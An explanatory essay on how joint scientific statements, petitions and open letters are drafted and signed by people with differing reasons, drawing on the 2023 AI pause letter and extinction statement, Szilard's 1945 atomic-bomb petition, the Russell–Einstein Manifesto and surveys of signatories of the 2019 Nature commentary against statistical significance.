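# Joint scientific statements and open letters: how people who agree on a conclusion for different reasons sign together

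## What is a joint scientific statement, and what does signing one mean?

A joint scientific statement is a text that several people, usually researchers, publish under their names as their shared position. The term covers open letters, petitions, declarations and manifestos. Everyone who endorses the text is a signatory, though only a few of them may have written it.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model at the time. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote one of the most widely read textbooks on AI, signed it. He told the World Economic Forum's podcast that regulation needed time to catch up, and that building machines more capable than people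 is irresponsible until someone knows how to keep control of them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, also signed. He said in Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023) that he signed because he was concerned about misinformation, and that he expected digital manipulation to make the 2024 election a "train wreck".

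The two men differ mainly in emphasis. Russell said in the same interview that he was not too concerned for the moment about GPT-4 going rogue, and that mass-produced disinformation was already quite feasible. Marcus thinks that future machines may be even harder to control than present ones. Still, each had his own main reason for signing, and nobody could learn either one from the list of names.

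### Who writes and who may object

Most people who sign an open letter did not help write it. Future of Life Institute staff wrote the pause letter after consulting Russell, the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI organisations, according to the Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Everyone else first heard of the letter when asked to sign. Marcus recalls in *I am not afraid of robots* that the text was final and perhaps thirty significant people had signed by the time he saw it. A month earlier, he and a Canadian member of parliament had proposed a temporary ban on wide deployment that would have let research continue. He preferred that proposal but set it aside because he thought a coalition mattered more.

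A person who objects to an open letter can decline to sign, or can sign and publish a reservation elsewhere, so signing is a loose commitment. The Institute wrote that not all signatories agreed with the letter "a hundred percent", and that this was fine.

*Petitions in scientific argumentation* (Hardwicke and Ioannidis, 2019) uses "petition" for any collection of signatures meant to influence decisions or practice, which includes an open letter with a public list of signatories. The paper examines a 2019 commentary in *Nature* in which three researchers urged scientists to abandon "statistical significance", the convention by which many fields sort results into findings and non-findings. The commentary appeared with the names of 854 signatories, but the three researchers told Hardwicke and Ioannidis that they did not see it as a petition.

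That commentary also shows how signing an open letter differs from co-authoring a paper. So many people had expressed interest that the authors asked *Nature* how to handle them, and the journal proposed three authors, with the others as signatories. Under the rules most medical journals follow, every author must contribute to the work, answer for it and approve the final version, and an author who dislikes a paragraph can hold up the paper until the others change it. The 854 signatories, by contrast, received a short description and an offer to see a near-final draft. Hardwicke and Ioannidis add the fair caution that nobody knows how fully each person on a very long author list meets the authorship requirements either.

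A declaration sets out principles that its signatories hold, and it need not make a specific request of a particular party. Organisations often sign declarations alongside or instead of individuals. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a text for keeping humans in charge of AI, carries the logos of trade unions, churches, family-policy institutes and campaign groups. A convening body or conference usually drafts the text, so outsiders who join late have as little say over the wording as the signatories of an open letter. It is also harder to tell what an organisation has committed itself to than what a person has, since the organisation's members may never have voted on the text.

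Expert panels are among the strictest forms of joint statement. A sponsoring body appoints the members, who argue over the draft for months and share responsibility for the whole report, including chapters outside their own fields. The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, let a committee member who cannot accept the consensus add a written dissent. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, government delegates must approve the summary for policymakers line by line, so people who did none of the research have a say over the wording. A name on a panel report is therefore better evidence of agreement with a given sentence than a name under an open letter, where the signatory could not change the sentence and may not have read it closely.

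### The parts of a statement

A full statement describes a situation, gives grounds (the factual beliefs and values from which the conclusion follows) and states a conclusion (what the signatories assert or ask for). If the conclusion asks somebody to act, that request is the demand, and whoever should act is the addressee. The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), has all five parts. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published two months later and now known as the extinction statement, is a single sentence with little more than one of these parts.

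| Part | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | AI systems are becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and laboratories are racing to build stronger ones that nobody can reliably control | None |
| Grounds | Propaganda and untruth, the loss of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, loss of control of civilisation | None, though the sentence presupposes that AI could cause extinction |
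| Conclusion | Developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war |
| Demand | A public and verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None |
| Addressee | All AI laboratories, and governments if the laboratories do not act quickly | None |

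A signature may cover some of these parts and leave others out. Marcus is unusually explicit about which parts he supported. He objected to the letter's description of the situation, which he thought made too much of how near artificial general intelligence (a machine that matches people at almost any intellectual task) was. He also thought the demand was badly defined, because outsiders did not know how large GPT-4 was, and he saw no realistic chance of a moratorium. He "held [his] nose" on both the description and the definition. He fully backed a later passage on refocusing research towards making present systems accurate, safe and transparent.

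The *Nature* commentary asked scientists to retire statistical significance. It also proposed renaming the "confidence interval" a "compatibility interval". Hardwicke and Ioannidis found it unclear whether the 854 signatories had endorsed only the call to retire statistical significance or the commentary more broadly. When they surveyed the signatories, some preferred to keep the name "confidence interval".

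Drafters can leave out points on which signers might disagree. In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about laying the groundwork for a future slowdown. In the newsletter commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi points out that the drafters did not spell out the full scope of the dangers, so that people could support the demand without endorsing a particular view of the risks.

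Where the drafters have not done this, signatories and readers can disagree afterwards about what the signatures meant. In the pause letter, the Institute asked laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write safety protocols that would ensure systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Suppose a signatory believes that nobody knows how to write such protocols. If the laboratories then adopt some and announce that they have met the requirement, a critic can reasonably ask why she endorsed the idea that six months would be enough. She can reply that the letter called for "at least" six months, which she took to mean as long as the work takes. The wording supports both readings, and she has little control over which one the public holds her to.

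### Four ways in which signatories' reasons differ

The common remark that a letter's signatories "signed for different reasons" can mean several things, which have different consequences. Struckman and Kupiec, at MIT, gathered replies from 37 early signatories of the pause letter, and their paper *Why They're Worried* (2023) contains examples of most of these meanings. Marcus gives another example in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*.

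1. Different but compatible evidence: the computer scientist Andrew Barto objected that AI developers ignore ordinary engineering caution, his colleague Moshe Vardi feared a flood of better phishing emails, and both can be right.
2. Factual beliefs that conflict: Elon Musk's fears centre, as Marcus understands them, on computers that rapidly improve themselves, which Marcus does not regard as an immediate possibility.
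3. Different values: the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America both endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.
4. Different purposes in signing: the software developer Simon Mendelsohn wanted to give humanity time to prepare, whereas the technology executive Alessandro Perilli expected no pause and wanted regulators to pay attention.

Signing together is easiest when the signatories' evidence is compatible, because one signatory's reasons don't undermine another's and one person can accept them all. O'Callahan (2023), a software developer who argued for the pause on his blog, listed the risks that moved its various supporters. He thought the possibility that AI destroys humanity was reason enough to support the pause, and that mass unemployment and similar social problems, taken together, were also enough on their own.

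Conflicting beliefs are more awkward, because at least one signatory must be wrong about the facts, though the conclusion may still be right. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, Marcus writes that he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, disagree over whether such networks understand the world, but seem to be converging on what to do about AI. The conflict can still matter later. Marcus's near-term worry is what he calls mediocre AI, unreliable software that companies deploy everywhere. If developers made language models much more reliable, that worry would shrink, but someone who fears very capable machines might become more alarmed.

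When signers differ in values, discoveries about AI will not necessarily bring them together, because they could agree on every fact and still care about different things. A page of logos shows who endorsed a declaration but not why, so in the listed example we can only infer the difference in values from what a religious body and a progressive political group exist to do. That inference is fairly safe here, though it would be much less safe for two professors in the same department.

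A signer's purpose is what they hope signing will achieve, and it is separate from their grounds. A person can have a purpose for signing a text without believing it. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought both the request and the reasons in the pause letter were wrong, but that he had seen its potential for public impact. Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as a first public statement from many technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market.

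Two signatories may differ in several of these ways at once. Russell and Marcus weigh the dangers differently, and they also differ in purpose. Russell described the pause as something regulators needed, while Marcus signed because he thought it was time for people "to speak up in a coordinated way".

### Two arguments from numbers

Organisers collect names because they expect the number of signatories to persuade someone. Hardwicke and Ioannidis distinguish two arguments that can be made from that number. The first is "N people support this view; therefore, this view deserves attention." The second concludes from the same premise that the view is correct.

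They do not dispute the argument for attention when the signatories want decision-makers to take up a cause. The Center for AI Safety says the extinction statement has an aim of this kind, which is to create common knowledge of how many experts take the severe risks seriously. Common knowledge means that the experts hold the concern, know that others hold it, and know that the others know. A researcher who has kept quiet for fear of looking foolish can then see that others share her concern. This works whatever each signatory's reasons for signing.

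They think the argument for correctness is arguably a fallacy, *argumentum ad populum*, because it treats a group's acceptance of a belief as a justification for it. A single scientist with better evidence can be right against thousands. In two of their examples, more than 1,900 people signed a petition in favour of research funders requiring open access to publications, and more than 1,700 signed another against Plan S, a European initiative to impose such a requirement. Both groups can deserve a hearing, but if numbers made a view correct, funders would have to conclude that such mandates are a good idea and that the leading example of one is a bad idea, or else side with the petition that had about two hundred more signatures. Still, almost a third of the *Nature* signatories who answered the survey had hoped that signing would make the argument more convincing.

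In *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus defends the pause letter by pointing to both its text and its signatories. He insists that critics should judge the letter by what it says, not by who wrote it. He also says the real news is that people who are not natural allies signed together, including himself and Bengio, who had a heated public debate in 2019. These points are consistent if the unlikely mix of signatories is a reason to read the letter and the text is what readers should then judge. In that case, a hundred signatures from rival camps would serve his purpose better than ten thousand from one camp.

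Both arguments need a reliable N, which is hard to establish. Struckman and Kupiec put the signatures on the pause letter at over 50,000 within two months, but the Future of Life Institute's page shows 31,810. The Institute has admitted that someone maliciously added false names in the first days. The list also omits people who agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is convinced that AI will destroy humanity unless developers stop, called the letter a step in the right direction and was glad that others were signing, according to *On the FLI Open Letter*, but he would not sign it. Marcus, who had signed the pause letter in March, did not sign the extinction statement in May, as the Taipei Times (2023) reported.

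The phrase "this view" causes more difficulty than the count. Baeza-Yates, Marcus and Mendelsohn all signed the pause letter. Of the three, only Mendelsohn wanted the pause for its own sake, and the published list doesn't record which signers did.

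## How are joint statements written so that people with different reasons can sign?

Anyone who drafts a joint statement has to decide how much to include before asking people to sign. With each added clause, readers learn more about what the signatories want, but each person invited has one more thing to object to.

### What an extra clause costs

Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 people to sign a text of five clauses. If 80% of them would accept any given clause, and accepting some clauses makes a person no more or less likely to accept the others, then 328 people (0.8 to the fifth power, or 33%) would accept all five. If the organiser cuts the text to a single clause, 800 can sign.

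In practice, the same people tend to object to several clauses. Suppose a statement has five clauses, and 200 of 1,000 potential signers reject each one. If the same 200 reject every clause, the other 800 can sign the full text, and cutting it to one clause adds no signers. If a different 200 reject each clause, nobody can sign the full text. A drafter therefore needs to know who objects to each clause, as well as how many, because dropping a clause adds signers only if some of the people who reject it would accept the rest.

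The calculation assumes that people refuse to sign any text they partly reject, but many will sign anyway. In the blog post *Abandon / Retire Statistical Significance*, the statistician Andrew Gelman announced that he had signed the 2019 *Nature* commentary and agreed with "all of it, with just a few minor issues". He listed a sentence he would delete, a remark about statistical power that he found misleading, a recommendation about intervals that bothered him and a reporting rule he disliked. If everyone in the example will accept one clause they reject, 737 of the 1,000 sign, including 410 who reject a clause.

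Zvi judged that "Pacing the Frontier" could not have said more without losing signatories, or gained more signatories without saying less. He may be right, but outsiders saw only the published version, so they can't compare it with a longer or shorter one.

### Drafting techniques

The simplest technique is to leave out whatever signatories might disagree about. The Center for AI Safety kept the extinction statement to one sentence and included no policy that anyone could oppose. Newspapers can also easily print a short text in full. But readers cannot tell whether the drafters left a subject out because people disagreed about it or because nobody thought of it.

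A drafter can also keep a clause but make its wording less specific. "Pacing the Frontier" uses the word "pacing" for AI development, where earlier campaigners wrote of a pause, a slowdown or a shutdown. Someone who wants development to go slightly slower and someone who wants it to stop for a year can both ask for the ability to pace it, though they may not discover how much they disagree until someone proposes a specific speed.

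A joint statement can leave out its signatories' reasons and still make an exact demand. Two people can ask for the same ban on nuclear tests, one because she fears fallout and the other because he wants to freeze a rival's arsenal, and neither has to endorse the other's reason. However, a change in the facts can satisfy one signatory and not the other. Moving tests underground, for instance, may satisfy her because it releases little fallout, but the rival could still develop its arsenal.

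People who are undecided about an action can still sign a statement that asks only for preparation. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, signed "Pacing the Frontier" and commented that he did not know whether or when it might be necessary to slow AI down, but that having no plan for doing so would be negligent. Zvi also endorsed the letter, although until shortly before it appeared he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down for the sake of it. This approach hides how many of the 1,224 signatories already want a slowdown. It also depends on readers respecting the distinction between preparing and acting, which Zvi complains many opponents immediately ignored.

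The most candid option is to print signatories' reservations with the statement. The drafter leaves the common text alone and lets a signatory qualify it in a note, so readers see both the agreement and the disagreement. This suits a short list of signatories, because hardly anyone would read a thousand notes.

When a letter has a longer list of signatories, its organisers can collect personal comments instead, as "Pacing the Frontier" did on its website. Signatories can then give their own reasons without asking anyone else to accept them. But the comments come from people who like writing them, so readers may assume that a few articulate signatories are typical.

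A separate background document lets the drafter argue at length without asking signatories to agree to the whole argument. The physicist Leo Szilard (1945) wrote one, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, to accompany the petition he circulated against using atomic bombs on Japan. In a postscript, he told colleagues that anyone who wanted to sign "ought to read not only the petition but also this covering letter". It is hard to say whether someone who signed after reading the letter had endorsed it as well. The addressee may also receive the petition without the letter and never learn what else the signatories were given to read.

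### Szilard's petition of July 1945

Szilard had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and was working at the Chicago Metallurgical Laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the atomic bomb. Germany's defeat had removed the original reason for the work, and he wanted scientists to go on record before the army used the weapon.

Leo Szilard told colleagues in the covering letter to his 1945 petition on the atomic bomb that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations". He conceded that the President might well decide on grounds of expediency, but expediency could support arguments both for and against using the bomb, and he saw no point in putting them into a short petition.

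Szilard knew that the text left out much of what its signatories disagreed about. In draft notes, now among his papers at the UC San Diego Library, he wrote that many of them no doubt had reasons of expediency as well as moral ones. Many feared trouble with Russia if the bomb fell on Japan, but they disagreed about what to do next. Those who thought that the chances of an agreement with Russia would improve might want to postpone any demonstration of the bomb, while those who thought that delay would breed distrust might want one soon. Szilard could not have written a paragraph on timing that both groups would sign.

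He wrote the petition twice. Szilard (1945), in *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, dated the first circulated version 3 July. The final version, which Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated 17 July, has the same number of paragraphs and much of the same wording. The main differences are these:

| | Draft of 3 July | Final text of 17 July |
|---|---|---|
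| Description of the bombs | "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" | "new means of destruction" |
| American air raids on Japan | Compared with German raids on English cities, which Americans had condemned | No mention |
| The world after the war | A warning that whoever uses the bomb first may open an era of devastation | The same warning, with new passages on rival powers holding such bombs, the danger to American cities and America's duty of restraint |
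| Demand | No atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war" | No atomic bombs unless Japan knows the detailed surrender terms and has refused them; the President should then weigh the moral responsibilities |

Accounts differ on how much Szilard conceded in this rewriting. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, claimed that Szilard had first asked that the bomb not be used and that his colleagues' objections forced him to accept its use after a warning. The historian Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, compared the two versions and concluded that Szilard had changed the tone but not the substance. Szilard had already written in the first draft that the United States should not use the bomb "at least not unless" it published its terms and gave Japan an opportunity to surrender.

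Both men have a point, because Szilard's first draft included the condition in its argument but not in its demand. Kirstein is right that the final petition contains no new exception, but a busy President might read only the last paragraph, and that paragraph changed from an almost flat refusal to a conditional one.

The new passages also make the petition less purely moral than Szilard claimed. Someone who cared only about the safety of American cities could find a reason to sign in the final text, but much less of one in the draft.

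The draft had 59 signatures, according to an editor's note under it, though Szilard later remembered about 53. The final text had 70. The net gain of 11 is modest for two weeks' work, and some people who signed the first version may have declined the second.

Scientists at the project's Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, who had received the first draft, dealt with their disagreements by writing their own texts. Eighteen of them agreed with Szilard "in essence" but replaced his last paragraph. They wanted the President to approve the bomb only if Japan had been able to surrender on terms that allowed it peaceful development, Japan had received convincing warnings of a new weapon, and America's allies shared the responsibility. Another 67 signed a petition for a demonstration before any unrestricted use. Szilard's own petition requested neither a demonstration nor a warning about the bomb. Gest,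 one of the 67, puts the total across the three texts at about 152 in the memoir *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* and considers their message essentially the same, but that total combines people who asked for different things.

The army, meanwhile, wanted to know what the Chicago scientists thought. Compton had the chemist Farrington Daniels poll them in mid-July, and about 150 of some 250 replied, according to Ptak (2008). Each voter chose the closest of five courses of action. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these totals:

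| Course of action | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring a prompt surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
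| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Only 19 voters wanted to rule out military use, so at least 40 of the 59 people who signed Szilard's first draft either did not vote or chose an option that could end in an attack. Presumably many had signed with the condition in the third paragraph in mind and paid less attention to the demand in the last paragraph.

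People later drew opposite conclusions from the same ballots. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, a senior officer on the project, added the top two rows and wrote that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960, *U.S. News and World Report* added the second and third rows and reported that 72% favoured a demonstration first. Both majorities include the 69 people who chose a military demonstration, the most popular option and one of the vaguest. Kirstein notes that "military demonstration" could mean a limited strike on a military target, but that people often used it as a euphemism for bombing military and civilian targets alike.

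Officials treated the petition in much the same way. In 1946, R. Gordon Arneson, who kept the minutes of the government's advisory committee on the bomb, described the final text as urging that the bomb not be used in the war, and left out the condition. Nichols had advised his superior in July 1945 that the petitions from Chicago and Oak Ridge, taken together, generally supported the existing plans. Softening the demand may have won Szilard support among his colleagues, but it did not prevent these opposite misreadings, and Truman never saw the petition.

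### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955

Ten years later, the philosopher Bertrand Russell faced a harder version of Szilard's problem, because he wanted signatures from both sides of the Cold War. After a BBC broadcast on the danger of nuclear war in December 1954, he set out to obtain an authoritative scientific statement on what such a war would do, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. If only Western liberals or only communists had signed it, the government on the other side could easily have dismissed it.

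Einstein agreed to sign Russell's statement in a letter of 11 April 1955, a week before he died. McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement* lists nine others who joined them. They included Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and prominent communist, Leopold Infeld, a professor in Warsaw, behind the Iron Curtain, and the Americans Hermann Muller, Linus Pauling and Percy Bridgman. Russell had gathered signatures across the political divide, but none of the eleven signatories was a Soviet citizen.

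In Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), the signatories write as human beings, not as members of any nation or creed, and promise to avoid words that would appeal to one side more than the other. They close by urging governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war cannot further their purposes and to settle disputes peacefully, but they do not ask either side to disarm first.

Russell also allowed additions to the text. The signatories called for a politically neutral conference of scientists on nuclear weapons, and a bibliography published by Pugwash, the organisation that came out of that conference, credits Joliot-Curie with an essential part in getting the call included. In the worked example, every extra clause reduces the number of people who will sign, but a clause that a hesitant signatory has asked for can increase it.

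Joliot-Curie still had objections on the eve of publication, and his representative came to see Russell at half past eleven that night. Russell could not change the text because Einstein had signed it and since died, and there was no time to consult the other signatories. He offered to print the objections as notes and read them out with the manifesto the next morning, a solution he had already used for one of the Americans. Some time after midnight, the representative accepted and signed on Joliot-Curie's behalf. Physics Today's *Russell-Einstein manifesto* records that the press conference took place at Caxton Hall in London on 9 July.

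The text has three notes, two from Joliot-Curie and one from Muller. Joliot-Curie wished to add "as a means of settling differences between States" to the question of whether mankind will renounce war. Taken literally, this wording leaves room for revolutions and wars against colonial rule, which many communists supported. He also wanted the predicted limits on national sovereignty "to be agreed by all and in the interests of all". Muller took a general reduction of armaments to mean "a concomitant balanced reduction of all armaments". The Soviet Union had the larger army in Europe, and Muller probably did not want the West to give up its nuclear weapons while that army stayed the same size.

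So each man guarded against a reading that would have favoured the other side. If Russell had dealt with their worries by using vaguer words, readers would never have known about them. None of the notes applies to the closing appeal to governments, which all eleven signed as written.

### Collecting and checking the names

The number of signatures depends first on who gets the chance to sign. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how military authorities stopped Szilard's petition at Oak Ridge as a security risk. The physicist Edward Teller planned to circulate it at Los Alamos, where the bombs were built, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, talked him out of it. Because of secrecy, most Manhattan Project workers did not even know they were making a bomb. The petition's seventy signatures are therefore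 a poor guide to how many people on the project would have signed.

Organisers today restrict access to drafts for more benign reasons. Gelman's readers could request the draft of the *Nature* commentary if they promised to keep it to themselves, because the journal had a strict embargo (a ban on disclosure before the publication date). The deadline was also tight, and people who already agreed with the message could sign without requesting the draft. This saved time, but some signatories might have read only a summary.

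"Pacing the Frontier" was open to employees of frontier AI companies. Soon after publication, one reader compared the number of signatories with staff numbers from LinkedIn and estimated that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These figures don't reliably measure support, because the count doesn't distinguish people who refused from people who were never asked, and Zvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people.

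Organizers also have to check that the signatories are real. The Future of Life Institute had trouble with false names in the first days of the pause letter. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety required signatories of the extinction statement to confirm through their work email addresses. Some overlooked the confirmation message, and staff still had to check doubtful addresses by hand. Staff also decided whether each person was notable enough to list, because they thought a selective list would have more authority. These checks delayed the addition of new names when public attention was highest.

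Signatories don't have to be listed under their legal names. An OpenAI employee known online as roon signed "Pacing the Frontier" under his real name, and the organisers told him that "roon" would be cooler. The pseudonym probably identifies him better to readers who follow him online, but other readers have to trust that the organisers know who he is.

Mistakes happen on short lists too. The first release of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto accidentally omitted Max Born's name. Szilard's petition had 70 signatures spread over nine copies, and Kirstein found that historians and officials gave totals ranging from "about sixty" to 155.

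Szilard also worried that officials would punish the people who signed. He put the signed copy in a sealed envelope and asked that only someone authorised to open the President's mail see the names. Officials nevertheless drew up lists that sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who published the text and names of Szilard's final petition online, infers that the lists were meant for retaliation. Kirstein found signs of continued surveillance but no evidence of a purge. Fear of punishment alone can keep people from signing, and a drafter cannot fix that with better wording.

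Organisers also choose the order of the names. Russell listed his signatories alphabetically, which put Born first and Russell second to last, but people still named the text after its two most famous signatories, Russell and Einstein. The Center for AI Safety put prominent scientists and company heads at the top of its list. Journalists in a hurry see those names first, and may well attribute the first few signatories' reasons to everyone else who signed.

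### Can a text that suits everyone still be definite?

A text can have content even if people with opposed beliefs can all sign it. One way to check is to look for somebody who would have refused. Szilard's petition clearly passes this test. At Oak Ridge, the chemist George Parker and a colleague wrote a counterpetition in which they rejected the fear of international outrage and accused Szilard of endangering security. The 23 Chicago voters who wanted the most effective military use would also have had little reason to sign his petition.

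A second check is to ask what the addressee would have to do to comply. An outsider could check the first part of Szilard's final demand, that the United States publish its terms and Japan refuse them. The second part, that the President weigh his moral responsibilities, is much looser, since he could satisfy it by considering them briefly and then proceeding as planned. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto also combines a loose request with a checkable one. Governments could claim at any time to be seeking peaceful settlements, but anyone could check whether scientists held the conference it called for, which they did in July 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. "Pacing the Frontier" is clear about its addressee (the US government) and the kind of work it requests, but it sets no budget or date, so a government could comply by doing very little.

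A narrow demand can therefore be definite even when the signatories' reasons have little in common, but it can still miss what many of them wanted. On 26 July 1945 the Allies published terms for Japan in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan had not accepted them when the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. An official could argue that this met the condition in Szilard's petition, though a signatory might reply that the terms were not detailed enough. The eighteen scientists at Oak Ridge had asked for convincing warnings of a new weapon, and Kirstein points out that the Allies did not mention an atomic weapon in the Declaration. The Oak Ridge petition had about a quarter as many signatures as Szilard's, but nobody could plausibly claim that the government had met its request.

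## What do signatories say when they are asked why they signed?

Researchers asked signatories of two of the statements described above, the 2019 *Nature* commentary against statistical significance and the 2023 pause letter, why they had signed. Most of the people they wrote to did not reply. Those who did often disagreed with each other, and sometimes with the text they had signed, in ways that nobody could have guessed from the list of names.

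### "Retire statistical significance"

Many fields judge a result by its P-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. By convention, a P-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane, who wrote the *Nature* commentary, objected to this cut-off, especially when researchers take a P-value above it as proof of no effect. They did not want to abolish P-values, but asked scientists to stop using them "dichotomously to decide whether a result refutes or supports a hypothesis", as quoted by Gelman in *Abandon / Retire Statistical Significance*.

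Hardwicke and Ioannidis emailed all 854 signatories on 4 April 2019, about two weeks after the commentary appeared, and closed their survey a fortnight later without sending reminders. They asked ten multiple-choice questions, all optional. The survey was so strictly anonymous that when one scientist wanted to withdraw, they could not tell which answers to delete. They received 248 replies, a response rate of 29%. These are the main results:

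| Question | Replies |
|---|---|
| How did you decide to sign? | 77% read the draft first; 17% relied on the summary |
| How far do you agree with the published text? | 15% with every word; 39% with the large majority of it; 39% with the majority; 1% with a minority |
| What did you think signing would do for the argument? (several answers allowed) | 83% draw attention to it; 31% make it more convincing |
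| For which fields is the proposal appropriate? | 38% all of science; 50% their own field and perhaps others, but not necessarily all; 2% other fields but mostly not their own; 2% mostly inappropriate at this point |
| Which mistake is more serious or common? | 11% wrongly claiming "no difference"; 19% claiming associations that don't exist; 66% both equally |

On the second question, 93% of respondents agreed with most of the text, but only 38% thought it appropriate to abandon statistical significance across all of science, as the authors had urged. Half answered only for their own field. That is reasonable for an epidemiologist who doesn't know how physicists use significance tests, but a physicist then learns very little from her signature. Six people thought the proposal mostly inappropriate at that point, although they had signed a call for it.

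The figures for agreement with the text are slightly flawed because a mistake by Hardwicke left out the option "large majority" for up to an hour, and 25 people finished the survey before he corrected it. Sixteen respondents also said they had not read the final version, but only five gave that answer when asked how far they agreed with it. The others presumably rated their agreement based on the draft or the summary.

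Respondents also differed from the authors over what was wrong. Amrhein and his colleagues concentrated on false claims of "no difference", but only 27 respondents thought this the more serious mistake, while 46 were more worried about false claims of an association. Those 46 may have signed because they thought the same remedy would help with both.

Many also had doubts about the remedy. Some 61% were at least a little concerned that without the concept of significance people would interpret results subjectively and with biased preconceptions, and 39% were at least a little concerned that the scientific literature would get worse overall. Most of these concerns were slight, and only three people were very concerned about the literature.

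Hardwicke and Ioannidis then gave the signatories a real case. In a trial of two treatments for septic shock, 43% of patients died on the older treatment and 35% on the newer one, with a P-value of 0.06. The published conclusion was that the treatments did not differ. David Spiegelhalter, a leading statistician who had signed the commentary, called this conclusion "appalling science" in the *Financial Times*. Asked whether the new treatment "clearly reduced mortality", 61% of respondents agreed to some degree and 31% disagreed. At the extremes, 29 people answered that it was appalling science to claim there was no difference, and eight that it was appalling science to claim there was one.

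Hardwicke and Ioannidis go too far in taking the 31% to have agreed with the trial's published conclusion. A respondent could think the evidence too uncertain to say either that the treatment clearly worked or that it made no difference, and the commentary arguably recommends this attitude. However, the 29 and the eight do contradict each other, even though they signed the same text.

### What the signatories did in their own papers

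Hardwicke and Ioannidis also drew a random sample of 100 signatories and looked up what they had published in 2018. Sixty-two had published at least one article with quantitative data. In their most recent such article, 43 of the 62 had used "statistically significant" or a similar term, which the commentary asks scientists to stop doing.

This is weak evidence of inconsistency, because all the articles came out before the commentary. Some signatories may have changed their minds in the meantime, and reviewers or editors may have pressed others to use the term. Knowing what signatories meant to do next would be more useful.

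Diaz-Quijano, Calixto and da Silva wrote to the same 854 signatories in May 2019 for *How feasible is it to abandon statistical significance?* (2020) and received 151 valid replies, a response rate of 18%. Of those who replied, 65% strongly agreed and 32% partly agreed with retiring statistical significance, but only 23% expected never to use the concept again. Another 34% thought they were unlikely to use it, and the remaining 42% were neutral, said it depended on the occasion, or expected to use it.

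A researcher can believe that her whole field should drop a term and still use it while journals demand it, since she alone would suffer if her paper were rejected. Diaz-Quijano and colleagues mention this explanation, but they kept the questionnaire short and did not ask for reasons. They themselves thought scientists would do better to learn to use significance levels sensibly than to abolish them.

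Some of the comments they collected are harder to explain by pressure from journals. One signatory wrote that "we are not advocating to drop statistical significance altogether" and wanted people to use it more mindfully. This person had signed a commentary called "Retire statistical significance" but complained that the title misrepresented its spirit. Others agreed that there was a problem but wanted different solutions. One would add an estimate of the risk of a false positive to each P-value, another preferred a Bayesian measure, and a third thought that only replication could show whether a result was credible.

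Almost all the respondents (94%) said they had signed because of the arguments against statistical significance. Twelve also mentioned the journal's prestige and nine the authors' prestige, but nobody gave prestige as the only motive. The signatories of the *Nature* commentary therefore seem to have shared a main reason for signing, their dislike of how researchers use the 0.05 cut-off, but to have differed over how far to go and what to do instead.

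### Replies from a signatory and an opponent

Gelman, who had signed, and Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science who opposed the proposal, responded to the first survey in the same issue of the journal. In *When we make recommendations for scientific practice*, Gelman (2019) describes his signature as shorthand for agreeing with the commentary's general points and most of its recommendations. He signed because he thought it would do more good than harm. He was more comfortable signing than he would have been as one of 70 or 80 co-authors. The comparison applied to Ioannidis, who had been one of 71 co-authors on an earlier paper that proposed lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005.

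Gelman agrees with Hardwicke and Ioannidis that it is unclear how signing a petition advances a scientific argument. He replies that a recommendation for scientific practice is also a policy proposal, and that anyone who predicts its effects is doing speculative social science. He does not regard his signature as campaigning. But later in the same piece he calls long lists of signatories part of the necessary process of "influencing the influencers", which sounds much like campaigning. Both may be true, since a person can sign to report what he believes while an organiser uses the signature to impress editors.

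The three authors did not regard their commentary as a petition, but the headline over their invitation on Gelman's blog offered readers a "chance to sign a petition". People who found the commentary through the blog could easily have understood their signature differently from how the authors intended it.

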